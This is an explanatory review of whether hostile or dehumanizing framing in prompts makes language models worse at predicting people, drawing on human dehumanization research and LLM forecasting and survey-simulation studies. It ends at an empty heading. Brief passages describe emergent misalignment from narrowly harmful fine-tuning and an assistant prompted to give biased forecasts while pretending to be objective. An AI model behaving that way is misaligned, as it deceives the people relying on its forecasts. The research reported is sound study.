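# Does hostile or dehumanizing framing make AI systems worse at predicting people?

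## What the question asks and how hostile framing can enter

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. They can be used to predict what people will do, such as how a voter will answer a survey or whether a customer will cancel a contract. Whoever sets up such a system chooses the words that introduce these people, and sometimes the words are hostile. Hostile framing presents people as opponents, threats or inferiors, or gives the model an antagonistic role toward them. The question is whether this framing makes the model's predictions less accurate.

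Nobody appears to have published a direct test, in which researchers vary hostile framing and compare a current model's predictions with what real people went on to do. The evidence comes from related research on human judges and on machines, and one example helps show where each piece fits.

### One tenant, five routes

Suppose a property manager uses an assistant built on a language model and gives it this prompt:

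> A tenant is five weeks behind on rent. She has lived in the building for three years, was late once before, and answered the manager's last two messages within a day. Today the manager will email her an offer to spread the debt over four months. What is the probability that she replies within a week?

The tenant is the target, the person whose thoughts or behavior the model is predicting. The prediction is scored against the ground truth, which is a record of whether she replied within a week. A good answer may require mental-state inference (which psychologists also call theory of mind, or mentalizing), meaning working out what another person believes, wants, feels or intends. For example, she may doubt that the offer is genuine, or be too embarrassed to open the email.

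Hostility can reach this forecast by five routes. All of them leave the facts about the tenant as they were.

| Route | Hostile change |
|---|---|
| Description of the person | "The tenant is a leech who lives like a pig." |
| Expectation of hostility | "Be careful. Tenants in arrears lie." |
| Character the model plays | "You are a ruthless landlord who despises tenants." |
| Tone toward the model | "Get it right this time, you worthless machine." |
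| Training | The wording stays neutral, but developers have already trained the model on hostile or callous examples. |

The ruthless landlord would normally go into the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the user's request. The landlord is a persona, a character or role that the operator tells the model to adopt. A red-team persona is a special case in which the model has to think as an attacker or opponent to find weaknesses in a plan or product. A manager might ask for the tenant most determined to exploit the payment plan. The reply could help close loopholes, but the manager would learn little from it about what most tenants will do. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a chosen set of examples, instead changes the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), so the effect stays even when the prompt is polite.

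The warning about lying complicates the comparison because it makes a factual claim as well as expressing hostility. If tenants in arrears really do lie more than others, a model should take the warning into account. The insult to the machine contains no information about the tenant. A fair comparison has to separate the effect of any evidence in the hostile words from the effect of the framing.

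Framing alone can change a model's output. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) used matched prompts that kept the meaning constant and changed only the context around a message. Models often gave a more escalated reading when the message was presented as a matter of documentation, and often a less escalated one when the frame was institutional. These frames were not hostile, and a changed reading is not necessarily a worse one, so the finding does not show that hostile framing makes models worse at predicting people.

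### What counts as dehumanization

The description of the tenant is the only change in the table that plainly dehumanizes. Dehumanization means seeing or describing people as lacking human qualities, such as a complex mind, feeling or self-control. Most psychologists now treat it as a matter of degree, where an observer can grant someone some human capacities and deny them others (Vaes, Dapor and colleagues, 2026, *A Process Account of Dehumanization*). Researchers disagree about which capacities matter, and each answer suggests a different mistake about the tenant.

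Haslam (2006), in *Dehumanization*, distinguished two forms. In the animalistic form, an observer denies people the traits that set humans apart from animals, among them civility, self-control, moral sensibility and higher cognition, and sees them as coarse and driven by appetite. In the mechanistic form, the observer denies them human nature, meaning warmth, emotion, curiosity and individual agency, and sees them as cold, passive and interchangeable. Haslam drew on studies in which participants rated how much each personality trait sets humans apart from animals and how much it belongs to human nature. The two ratings were uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

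Applying the scheme to the tenant is an extrapolation, because Haslam was not studying prediction. Saying she "lives like a pig" would suggest that she will spend the money and ignore the email, whatever her record. Calling her "delinquent account 4417" would suggest that she is like any other account, and her two prompt replies would be overlooked.

Infrahumanization is a milder idea, the tendency to attribute to an out-group (people the observer places in a different group) fewer of the complex emotions that people regard as uniquely human. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025), these complex emotions include guilt and nostalgia, while fear and pleasure are among those that people think humans share with animals. A forecaster with this habit would recognize the tenant's fear of eviction but overlook her embarrassment, which may decide whether she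 writes back.

The evidence for infrahumanization has a measurement problem, though. Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*, had 600 people rate 250 emotion words and then examined the word lists from 152 studies. In 79.6% of the studies, the "uniquely human" emotions were also more prosocial, meaning that people associated them more with kindness to others. Participants who seemed to deny an out-group's humanity may therefore have been rating it as less nice. Vaes and colleagues reply that a replication that measured each trait's humanness separately still found out-group dehumanization beyond ordinary prejudice. They may be right, but most of the older studies cannot distinguish dehumanization from prejudice.

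The account most directly relevant to prediction concerns whether an observer thinks about another person's mind at all. In *Dehumanized Perception*, Harris and Fiske (2011) asked 119 undergraduates to describe a day in the life of a person in a photograph. Students who saw a homeless woman or a drug-addicted man wrote roughly as much as the other students but used fewer mental-state verbs. They did not rate these people as having fewer complex emotions, so the result is distinct from infrahumanization.

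The lapse looks like a default rather than an inability. Harris and Fiske cite their earlier brain-imaging work, in which activity in regions associated with thinking about minds rose when participants had to infer such a person's preferences. Predicting what the tenant will do already requires some of this thinking, which might weaken the effect in a forecasting task. The students' descriptions were never compared with anyone's actual day, so the experiment doesn't show whether the neglect made them less accurate.

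Dislike differs from dehumanization. A manager can loathe a tenant and still believe she has a full inner life, and people also dehumanize people they like. In *Denying Humanity*, Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues (2018) scanned participants' brains while they judged ten groups, including Europeans, Muslims and rats. Activity in parts of the left parietal and frontal cortex tracked how far participants dehumanized a group, while activity in the posterior cingulate cortex tracked how much they liked it. Research on children reviewed by Vaes and colleagues also supports the distinction. Children liked their own group more than an out-group well before they could reason about other people's beliefs, but only those who had begun to reason this way rated the out-group as less human.

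Framing someone as a rival may even have the opposite effect from dehumanizing them. The philosopher Kate Manne argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that only a human being can sensibly count as an enemy, a rival or a traitor. The warning "Tenants in arrears lie" treats tenants as rivals in this sense. A liar has a plan and a view of what the manager believes, so the warning could lead a model to reason more about what the tenant is thinking, but with suspicion, and to interpret a silence caused by a broken phone as strategy. The two attitudes do sometimes occur together. The same entry cites David Livingstone Smith's observation that Nazi ideologues regarded Jewish people as intelligent and highly competent, in what Smith treats as a paradigm case of dehumanization. Still, an experiment that treats "vermin" and "adversary" as the same kind of framing may find that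 their effects cancel.

### Three ways a forecast can get worse

Hostile framing could make predictions less accurate in several ways. Suppose two equal-sized groups of tenants receive an offer. Those who answered earlier messages promptly reply 80% of the time, and those who didn't answer them reply 40% of the time. A well-informed forecaster gives 0.8 to the first group and 0.4 to the second. Hostile framing could lower every forecast by the same amount, giving 0.6 and 0.2. It could remove the difference between the groups, so that everyone gets 0.6, which is correct on average but useless for deciding whom to telephone. Or it could add random noise, so that the forecasts still average 0.8 and 0.4 but vary between runs for reasons unrelated to the tenant.

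*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) builds a statistical model around this division and illustrates it with a game in which a forecaster gives the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. Without further information, the right answer is 0.25. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss should move to 0 or 0.5, and this movement reflects information. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will answer 0.36, which is bias. A forecaster who mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the relevant one will answer 0 and 0.5 as often as the informed forecaster does, but all of the movement is noise. Telling these last two forecasters apart requires comparing their answers with outcomes over many rounds. For the same reason, one tenant's reply or silence is not enough to identify which kind of error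 a model has made.

The distinction matters in practice. A manager who knows that the assistant's predictions are 20 points too low can add 20 points, and can reduce noise by asking the question several times and averaging the answers. But if the model has given every tenant the same number, neither remedy restores individuation, the use of what is known about a particular person.

Two models can have nearly the same overall score but make different kinds of mistakes. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one open model on resolved news questions, changing only the rule used to reward forecasts. Two of the copies had nearly equal Brier scores (the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where lower is better), at 0.1648 and 0.1653. The copy with the slightly better score was better at ranking events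 that happened above events that did not, while the other's probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies. The questions were about tariffs and elections rather than tenants, but a hostile prompt might similarly leave the total score nearly unchanged while altering the kind of mistake the model makes.

### An answer in character and a best forecast

Suppose a model playing a ruthless landlord says "They never answer" and puts the chance of a reply at 5%. That figure could equally be the model's own estimate or a number that fits the character.

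In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether models playing a role internally represent the character's beliefs as true. They had open models play historical figures such as Darwin, using system prompts that set out the character's identity, era, style of speech and limits of knowledge. They then applied truth probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Under the system prompts, the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, took on the identity every time. On the probes, false claims that the character would have believed scored as somewhat less false than matched claims he would have rejected, but still close to false.

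Fine-tuning the model on in-character answers moved such claims only 0.05 of the way from false to true, and the model defended 14% of them when challenged. The effect was larger with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, leads a model to behave badly on unrelated topics. The most affected falsehoods, which concerned historical atrocities, moved 0.28 of the way, and the model defended 56% of the false claims tested. Hostility from training may therefore change a model's beliefs more than hostility from a role does, although a probe can detect plausibility rather than belief, and the experiment tested facts rather than predictions about people. A model also works out a forecast on the spot, so a persona could distort its reasoning even if its stored knowledge stays intact.

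Instructions can produce bad forecasts more directly. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), which studied people forecasting with a model's help, included an assistant prompted to neglect base rates and be overconfident while pretending to be objective. Poor forecasts from such an assistant are evidence that it followed the prompt, and they don't measure how well the model could have predicted.

In the tenant case, the manager can check whether the framing damaged the prediction by making two separate requests with the landlord prompt still in place, first for an answer in character and then for the model's best probability with the role set aside. If only the in-character number drops, the persona has changed only the role-play. The framing has damaged the prediction if the second number also drops and does worse against the ground truth. The in-character number still matters in practice, since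 a manager who sees "5%" may never send the offer.

### The hypothesis and its rival

The hypothesis is that hostile framing makes a model's best forecasts of people less accurate when the facts are held constant. The framing could shift every estimate toward bad behavior, reduce the influence of what is known about the individual, or make the answers erratic.

The rival hypothesis is that wariness improves predictions when the people being predicted really are hostile. Satopää and colleagues count unfounded accusations as one direction of systematic error and failure to call out cheaters as the other, and a model that starts out too trusting makes the second error. Suppose only 30% of tenants in arrears in one building answer such offers. If a model forecasts 60% under a neutral prompt and 35% after the warning about lying, the warning makes its forecast more accurate. In a building where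 60% reply, the same warning would make the forecast less accurate.

In both buildings the warning only lowers the model's forecast and doesn't help it tell which tenants will write back. A stronger version of the rival view holds that suspicion adds information by directing attention to real signs of evasion, such as a disconnected phone or a changing story. A test that separates these possibilities needs cooperative and hostile targets in the same set, and it has to check whether the warned model lowers its forecast more for the tenants who stay silent.

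## How language models misjudge people under neutral prompts

A model's forecast may already be biased under a neutral prompt, and the direction of that bias affects whether a hostile prompt helps or hurts. The warning that tenants in arrears lie improved the forecast for one building only because the model had overestimated the tenants' honesty. It would have made the forecast worse if the model had underestimated their honesty. Models' errors under neutral prompts vary by task, and two models can err in opposite directions on the same question.

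### A kinder view of a whistleblower

The most detailed evidence about motives comes from *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, November 2026). In its main scenario, a physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague has billed a health insurer for treatments that never took place. Dr Bauer either tells nobody or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Respondents then rate twelve statements about Dr Bauer's motives from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three statements are about duty, three about concern for others, three about self-interest and three about the intent to harm or humiliate someone.

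The human ratings came from earlier research by Brotzeller and colleagues. In one sample, 125 people read the story as a recent event on their own team. In another, 742 people read it as something they had heard about later. Wu and Shi gave both versions to Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, with 200 simulated respondents for each of Dr Bauer's four choices. Each simulated respondent had an age, gender and student status drawn to match the human samples. Wu and Shi also ran four recent Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1). They reused ratings that Wu and Dreher (2026) had collected from five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*.

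The table shows the model ratings minus the human ratings, in scale points, for the case where Dr Bauer reported the fraud. Gemma's range for intent to harm also includes the case where Dr Bauer stayed silent.

| Motive | Gemma 4 12B | Four Claude models | Five earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | −0.08 to +1.36 | within 0.4, but +0.47 to +1.21 for the newspaper | +0.37 to +2.14 |
| Concern for others | +0.87 to +1.16 | +0.59 to +1.59 | +0.59 to +2.40 |
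| Self-interest | −0.87 to −1.24 | −0.10 to −1.46 | −0.56 to −1.89 |
| Intent to harm | −0.47 to −0.97 | −0.08 to −1.71 | −0.69 to −2.35 |

The models rated people favorably only when they spoke up. When Dr Bauer stayed silent, Gemma rated him lower than humans did on every motive, including duty and concern for others. Like humans, it rated his intent to harm highest when he went to the newspaper.

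The five earlier models broadly reproduced the human ranking of Dr Bauer's moral character, but they differed from people in rating his concern for others. When he reported instead of staying silent, human ratings of his concern hardly changed (−0.01 points), while every model's rose by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. Wu and Dreher also found that people who saw an intent to harm thought less of his character, and that this link was weaker in four of the five models. A prompt that raised a model's ratings of malice might therefore change its verdict on character less than it would change a person's, although these are only correlations between ratings given together.

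The gap was wider without a list of motives to choose from. In a parallel scenario, an insurance employee called Stephan learns that colleagues have misled customers. Brotzeller and colleagues had asked 201 people to explain his response in their own words, and Wu and Shi had Gemma complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each of his four possible responses. Of the 201 people, 23 named a hostile motive, such as revenge or embarrassing the colleagues, with rates from 8.5% to 16.3% depending on the response. Gemma named one in 1 of 400 completions, with rates from 0% to 1%. Wu and Shi kept only the first sentence of each completion, which is slightly unfair to the model because it left less room for a second motive, but that probably doesn't explain a difference this large.

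### Reading a motive inside the model

Gemma might detect malice but leave it out of its answer, perhaps because its training discouraged accusing people who report fraud. Or it might barely detect malice at all. A prompt that only gave it permission to be blunt could correct the first problem but not the second.

Wu and Shi tried to tell these apart with linear probes, the same kind of tool that Sturgeon and colleagues used to test whether role-playing models treat a character's beliefs as true. The method has four steps:

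1. They wrote 70 everyday events, such as telling a landlord or a coach about something, in four versions each. The versions differ only in the sentence that states why the person acted.
2. They put these texts into the survey format and recorded Gemma's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes, at the point where the model is about to give its rating.
3. For each motive, they fitted a formula that multiplies every number in the list by a weight and adds up the results. The fitting chooses weights that give high scores to texts stating the motive and low scores to the others. The finished formula is the probe.
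4. They applied the probe to the activations from the whistleblower scenario.

A raw probe score has no natural unit, so they rescaled it:

> internal reading = (score − A) / (B − A)

Here A is the average score of texts stating the opposite motive, and B is the average score of texts stating the motive. A reading of 0 means the scenario looks like the first set of texts, and a reading of 1 means it looks like the second. Wu and Shi treated intent to harm as the opposite of duty, and self-interest as the opposite of concern for others. They then used Gemma's ratings of the same texts to put its ratings of the scenarios on the same scale. A rating below the internal reading would suggest that Gemma was underreporting the motive.

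These were the results when Dr Bauer went to the compliance office:

| Motive | Internal reading | Gemma's rating, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

For the two hostile motives, Gemma's ratings differed only slightly from the internal readings, within the margin of error, so the probes gave no evidence of hidden malice. For the two kind motives, the ratings were well above the internal readings. Gemma rated Dr Bauer's sense of duty even higher than it rated duty in texts that state it outright. The results for reports to the authorities were similar. Wu and Shi conclude that the model represents malice only weakly and adds virtue when it answers.

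The first half of that conclusion depends on whether the probe can detect malice. The evidence is good for intent to harm, since the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the scenario said that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt. The evidence is weaker for self-interest. A sentence that made the two physicians rivals for a position raised Gemma's self-interest rating by 0.50 but the internal reading by only 0.03. The probe seems to miss self-interest that a reader has to infer, so the low reading for that motive may partly reflect the probe's limitations.

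### What a grudge changed, and what steering changed

Gemma could attribute malice when the prompt gave it a reason to. When Wu and Shi inserted a sentence giving Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, between 55% and 93% of completions named a hostile motive. A sentence of similar length about moving an armchair left the figure at 0% to 7%. In the hospital scenario, adding a reason for resentment raised the internal reading of intent to harm by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

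A grudge is evidence about the person, so the result shows that the model responds to facts. It doesn't show what an insult or a suspicious tone would do. No human participants read the version with the grudge, so 93% could be far too high. The other percentages also call for caution, because the irrelevant armchair detail raised the share of completions that named duty from 35% to 72% when Stephan reported internally, and lowered it from 35% to 9% when he went to the regulator. Malice remained nearly absent despite this change, but exact figures from a single wording deserve little weight.

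Wu and Shi also changed Gemma's internal state directly, a technique called steering, while keeping the prompt the same. They took the average activation for texts stating a motive, subtracted the average for texts stating its opposite, and added a multiple of the difference to the activation just before the model answered. Without steering, Gemma's ratings averaged 0.70 points below human ratings for intent to harm and 0.89 below for self-interest. Adding about nine tenths of the difference for either motive brought both averages to roughly the human level.

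Steering either hostile motive also raised the rating for concern for others, which was already 0.53 points too high. It ended up 0.78 or 1.15 points too high, depending on the motive steered. The pattern was different for duty, whose rating changed very little until the push against it reached 0.8 of the full difference, and then fell steeply.

Steering Gemma toward self-interest also produced a correct average but wrong answers about particular cases. Gemma still rated self-interest 0.77 points too low when Dr Bauer went to the authorities, and now rated it 0.45 points too high when he stayed silent. Steering toward intent to harm was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.23 points across his four choices. A suspicious prompt may affect a model differently from steering, but it could easily have the same weakness of correcting the average while leaving particular cases wrong.

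### What the whistleblower results can't settle

Wu and Shi used probes on only one model. The ratings of nine other models fit the same pattern, but similar ratings can have different causes in different models. A linear probe can also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. All the comparisons with people concern whistleblowers, who are easy to admire. Models may not give a tenant who is behind on rent the same benefit of the doubt.

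The models' ratings were wrong as predictions of how people judge a whistleblower. The prompt asked each model to answer as a particular member of the public would, and real members of the public had answered the same questions. The human ratings are not evidence of anyone's true motives, since Dr Bauer is fictional, and human readers may be too quick to suspect him. It is an open question whether the models would also be wrong about what a real whistleblower does next.

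### Expecting people to be too rational

Older research did score predictions against recorded behavior. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles. A typical problem might offer $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. A purely rational chooser here takes the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

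The models' predictions followed the expected-value rule, which picks the gamble with the higher average payoff, more closely than people's choices did. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule, while real choices had a correlation of 0.48 with it. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and real choices was 0.61. Part of the error arises because people disagree. If 60% of them take the better gamble, a model that always predicts that choice is in effect predicting 100%. Asking GPT-4o for the percentage who would choose each option reduced its mean squared error from 0.16 to 0.13.

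In an extra check, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict a monkey's choices and compared the predictions with what humans had chosen. With step-by-step reasoning, the monkey predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with human choices, against 0.53 to 0.55 when the prompt described a man or woman of a given age. Without step-by-step reasoning, the monkey prompt did no better than the human ones. The result shows that assuming less self-control and calculation, as animalistic dehumanization does, can accidentally correct a forecast that assumed too much of them. It is not a test of hostile framing, because the prompt expressed no contempt and wasn't about people.

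People make the same mistake about one another. In a second experiment, the models judged how much someone's choice among bags of candy revealed about that person's tastes. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants, who also treated the chooser as almost perfectly rational. A model's agreement with human observers is therefore a poor guide to how accurately it predicts human behavior.

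Liu and colleagues first posted the paper in June 2024, and the models it tested are now old. The follow-ups from 2026 mostly examine what models choose for themselves, rather than how they predict people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models maximize expected gains unless their instructions suggest otherwise. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found similar behavior. GPT-5.2 chose a gamble over a sure amount in 99% of cases when the gamble had the higher expected value and in 3% when it had the lower. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 84% and 11%.

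Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers on preference tasks, but often gave rational answers on belief tasks. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between a standard and a premium product. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt made the purchase sound like a treat rather than a chore, and larger models did not reliably avoid this effect.

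Models can also be more generous than people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. People contributed less as the game went on, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose. A forecaster that predicted people would play like these models would overestimate cooperation, and making it somewhat more suspicious of people might improve its predictions.

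### Simulated survey respondents

Surveys allow a broader check because researchers can give a model facts about a real person and compare its answers with that person's own. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted later answers from members of a long-running Dutch panel. On questions from the panel's core surveys, GPT 5.4 exactly matched 48% of answers when it had no information about the respondent. It matched 53% when given background facts, a summary of the respondent's earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers. The best result from any model was 54%.

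Predictions about the whole population improved much more. For GPT 5.4, the distance between predicted and real answer distributions fell from 0.53 to 0.31, where 0 means identical. The models did best on questions that most people answer alike, and worst at predicting people with unusual answers.

Accuracy depends heavily on the information the model is given. In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026), Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues used summaries of people's past privacy choices to predict new ones, with up to 87% accuracy. Less relevant information can help very little. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), Lee, Perelli and colleagues built personas from film reviews, shopping histories and unrelated surveys, and these rarely predicted a group's answers better than a single demographic fact did. Wording also matters, even when it isn't hostile.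 In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (2026), Shor, Kennedy and Austin compared 18 models with US election survey data and found that the results were severely sensitive to how the prompt was phrased.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), *Answering the persona, not the person*, give the clearest account of how these answers go wrong. They built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from one real participant in the European Social Survey. Each prompt gave 31 facts about the participant, including country, age, feelings about household income and 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions on topics such as trust, religion and climate change.

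The models' answers correlated with the real person's at only 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini). They correlated more strongly, at 0.59 and 0.55, with the typical answer for someone with the same profile, which Suchecki and Florès estimated from the human data. Real people's own answers correlated with the typical answer at 0.44.

A forecaster who always gave the typical answer for each profile would have had a correlation of 0.44 with the real individuals, because the 31 facts explain only about 19% of the variation in people's answers (the square root of 0.19 is 0.44). This is a rough estimate of the best the models could have done. They did poorly partly because a profile reveals little about a person, and partly because they used the profile badly.

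The models relied too much on each person's profile. Relative to the total variation in human answers, the profile produced about three times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and more than twice as much in GPT-5-mini's. The models gave particular weight to facts that sounded similar to the question. Caring about nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for climate change, compared with 25% in people's answers, where a person's country mattered more. The same overreliance might make simulated partisans more partisan than real voters.

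The answers also clustered too tightly. On average, the most common option received about 46% of model answers and 30% of human answers. For example, 80% of Gemini's simulated respondents and 89% of GPT-5-mini's said they were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33% of real people. Only about one simulated respondent in a thousand was not interested at all, compared with one real person in five. Repeating the questions restored little of the missing variety. GPT-5-mini's answers varied only 12% as much between runs as human answers vary among people with the same profile.

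### What more suspicion would do

Suchecki and Florès measured the gap between the average simulated answer and the average human one, in standard deviations of the human answers. On whether most people can be trusted, one model was too positive and the other too negative. Both were too positive about whether people try to be fair and helpful, but by very different amounts. A hostile prompt could therefore improve some of these predictions and worsen others.

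The table shows the measured gaps and what they would become if a hostile prompt made every simulated respondent half a standard deviation more cynical. A positive number means the simulated respondents think better of others than real people do.

| Question | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Can most people be trusted? | −0.56 → −1.06 | +0.49 → −0.01 |
| Do most people try to be fair? | +0.17 → −0.33 | +1.06 → +0.56 |
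| Are most people helpful? | +0.51 → +0.01 | +1.02 → +0.52 |

GPT-5-mini's averages would improve on all three questions. Gemini's would improve only on helpfulness, and its average on trust would be almost twice as far from the human average. Researchers who tested one model on one question could therefore conclude that hostility helps or that it harms, depending on which model and question they chose.

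In practice, the change might be uneven and extreme. In *Sparks of Rationality*, models prompted to feel mild fear never gambled, an exaggerated form of the human tendency to gamble less when afraid. A prompt meant to correct a slightly charitable model could likewise make it far too suspicious. Even a well-judged correction may change only how much evidence the model needs before it calls someone hostile.

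The effect would also depend on the kind of hostility. Adversaries are usually calculating, so calling people adversaries could move predictions about gambles even closer to expected value. Those predictions were already too close to it. Comparing people to animals could move predictions away from expected value, as the monkey prompt did.

If a model has only a demographic profile, and its answers already correlate at only about 0.3 with the real person's, a dehumanizing description may make little visible difference because the answers reflect little about the individual. Hostile framing could reduce accuracy more when the prompt includes the person's own record, such as the tenant's two quick replies to her manager.

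## Whether dehumanizing others makes people worse at predicting them

Language models learn from what people write, so a model may copy the mistakes that people make about those they look down on. It is unclear from the research whether dehumanizing someone causes such mistakes, because none of the main studies made a person seem less human and then compared predictions with what that person thought, felt or did. The closest studies measured accuracy but did not try to change people's attitudes.

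### Strangers sharing their best and worst experiences

In *Recognizing humanity*, Simon and Gutsell (2021) put 72 people into 36 pairs of strangers. In 24 pairs both people were White, and in the other 12 one was Black and one was White. Each person described the most positive and the most negative experiences they were comfortable sharing, spending up to two minutes on each. The speaker and listener then separately watched the recordings and rated from moment to moment how the speaker had felt, from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive). Empathic accuracy was the correlation between the two sets of ratings. A listener who followed the ups and downs of a story could therefore score well even if they rated every moment two points too low.

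Simon and Gutsell had participants rate their partners on 40 traits, using Haslam's distinction between traits that set humans apart from animals and traits that set them apart from machines. Nobody encouraged the participants to think badly of each other. The researchers then ran six tests, pairing each of three measures of perceived humanity with each of the two kinds of story.

Only one of the six tests came close to showing a link. Listeners who credited their partner with more of the desirable traits that separate humans from animals, such as self-control, followed the partner's negative story more accurately. The standardized coefficient was 0.27, meaning that seeing the partner as one standard deviation more human was associated with accuracy 0.27 standard deviations higher. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.069, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical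 significance. A Bayesian analysis gave slightly stronger evidence for the link, with the data about four times as likely if it existed as if it didn't. The other five coefficients were between −0.08 and 0.10.

Even this one link is fragile. The trait ratings were unreliable, so Simon and Gutsell replaced the scoring method they had registered in advance, and the link did not hold up under the original method. They had also planned to test 60 pairs, but the pandemic stopped them at 36. With that sample, they had an 80% chance of detecting a coefficient of 0.38, so they could easily have missed a real effect of 0.27.

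Causation could also run the other way. Participants rated their partner's humanity after the conversation, and Simon and Gutsell accept that understanding someone well may make that person seem more human. A third factor could also explain the correlation. *The Association Between Emotional Expressions and Empathic Accuracy* (Lin, Simon and Gutsell, 2024), which reports a similar face-to-face experiment, found that listeners who showed more emotion themselves were more accurate. If expressive people also tend to see others as more human, accuracy and humanity ratings would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

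Simon and Gutsell also measured a possible mechanism, a brain rhythm that weakens when people watch someone else move. The rhythm weakened more in participants who saw their partner as less animal-like, regardless of the scoring method. But it did not predict how accurately participants read their partner's emotions, so the researchers found no sign that this kind of mirroring connects dehumanization to inaccuracy.

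The pairs also did a task in which each person had to anticipate the other's actions. They sat side by side and used two joysticks to balance a digital pendulum, without speaking or looking at each other. Perceived humanity did not predict their success in the initial analysis. An unplanned analysis that adjusted for how well each person had done alone found that pairs who credited each other with more emotional traits did better (p = 0.012). This result also disappeared under the original scoring.

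### What homeless people say they need

In *Demeaning*, Schroeder and Epley (2020) studied a more specific mistake. They define demeaning as assuming that psychological needs, such as meaning or self-esteem, matter less to other people than physical needs like food. They asked homeless people themselves, whereas Harris and Fiske did not check their students' descriptions of homeless people for accuracy.

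In one study, 107 students and 101 homeless people around the University of California, Berkeley rated how important three needs were to them, from 1 (somewhat important) to 10 (most important). They then predicted the ratings of a typical member of the other group.

| Need | Homeless people's own rating | Students' prediction | Students' own rating | Homeless people's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
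| Satisfying hunger | 7.29 | 8.76 | 7.65 | 6.87 |
| Feeling respected | 6.88 | 5.88 | 7.32 | 7.45 |
| Meaning and purpose | 8.23 | 5.79 | 8.02 | 8.24 |

The students overestimated how important hunger was to homeless people by about 1.5 points and underestimated how important meaning was by about 2.4. They would have made much better predictions by assuming that homeless people were like themselves, since the two groups' own ratings differed by less than half a point on every need. Homeless people made smaller errors about students, but their predictions were close to their own ratings, so they may have done well only because the groups happened to be similar.

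The same participants were asked about two real programs a local organization was considering, a meal program and a wellness program that offered counseling, support groups and similar services. Among homeless people, 52.1% said they would rather attend the wellness program, but only 24.3% of students thought a typical homeless person would. When asked which program should receive funding, 44.2% of homeless people chose the wellness program, while 22.9% of students thought a typical homeless person would.

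These percentages may overstate the students' error. Each student picked one program for a typical homeless person, rather than estimating what share of homeless people would prefer it. A student who believed that 55% would choose meals should have answered "meals", and would have been nearly right. On funding, most students picked the program that most homeless people chose. The ratings are better evidence of a mistake because their averages can be compared directly.

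People can also misjudge someone's needs and still judge their choices fairly well. In another study, Schroeder and Epley surveyed donors and recipients at a charity's Christmas event. Donors thought food mattered most to recipients and meaning least, while recipients ranked meaning first. Both groups were also asked to name a recipient's ideal gift. Of the 28 donors who answered, 57% said cash or an equivalent and 14% said food, compared with 68% and 14% of the 50 recipients who answered.

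The actual gifts were different. Of the 35 recipients who knew what their gift was, 80% received food and none received cash. Schroeder and Epley suggest that this may be partly because donors misunderstood recipients' needs. But donors guessed the ideal gift well, so convenience or custom could also explain the difference.

The mistake extends beyond groups that people commonly dehumanize. Participants rated the psychological needs of homeless people and drug addicts about as low as those of chimpanzees, but they also thought that activities such as work and travel served psychological needs less for an ordinary fellow survey-taker than for themselves. Part of this error probably arises because people know their own inner lives better than anyone else's. Schroeder and Epley measured existing beliefs rather than changing them, so the studies can't show how much a degrading description would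 worsen a prediction.

### Predicting people who disagree with you

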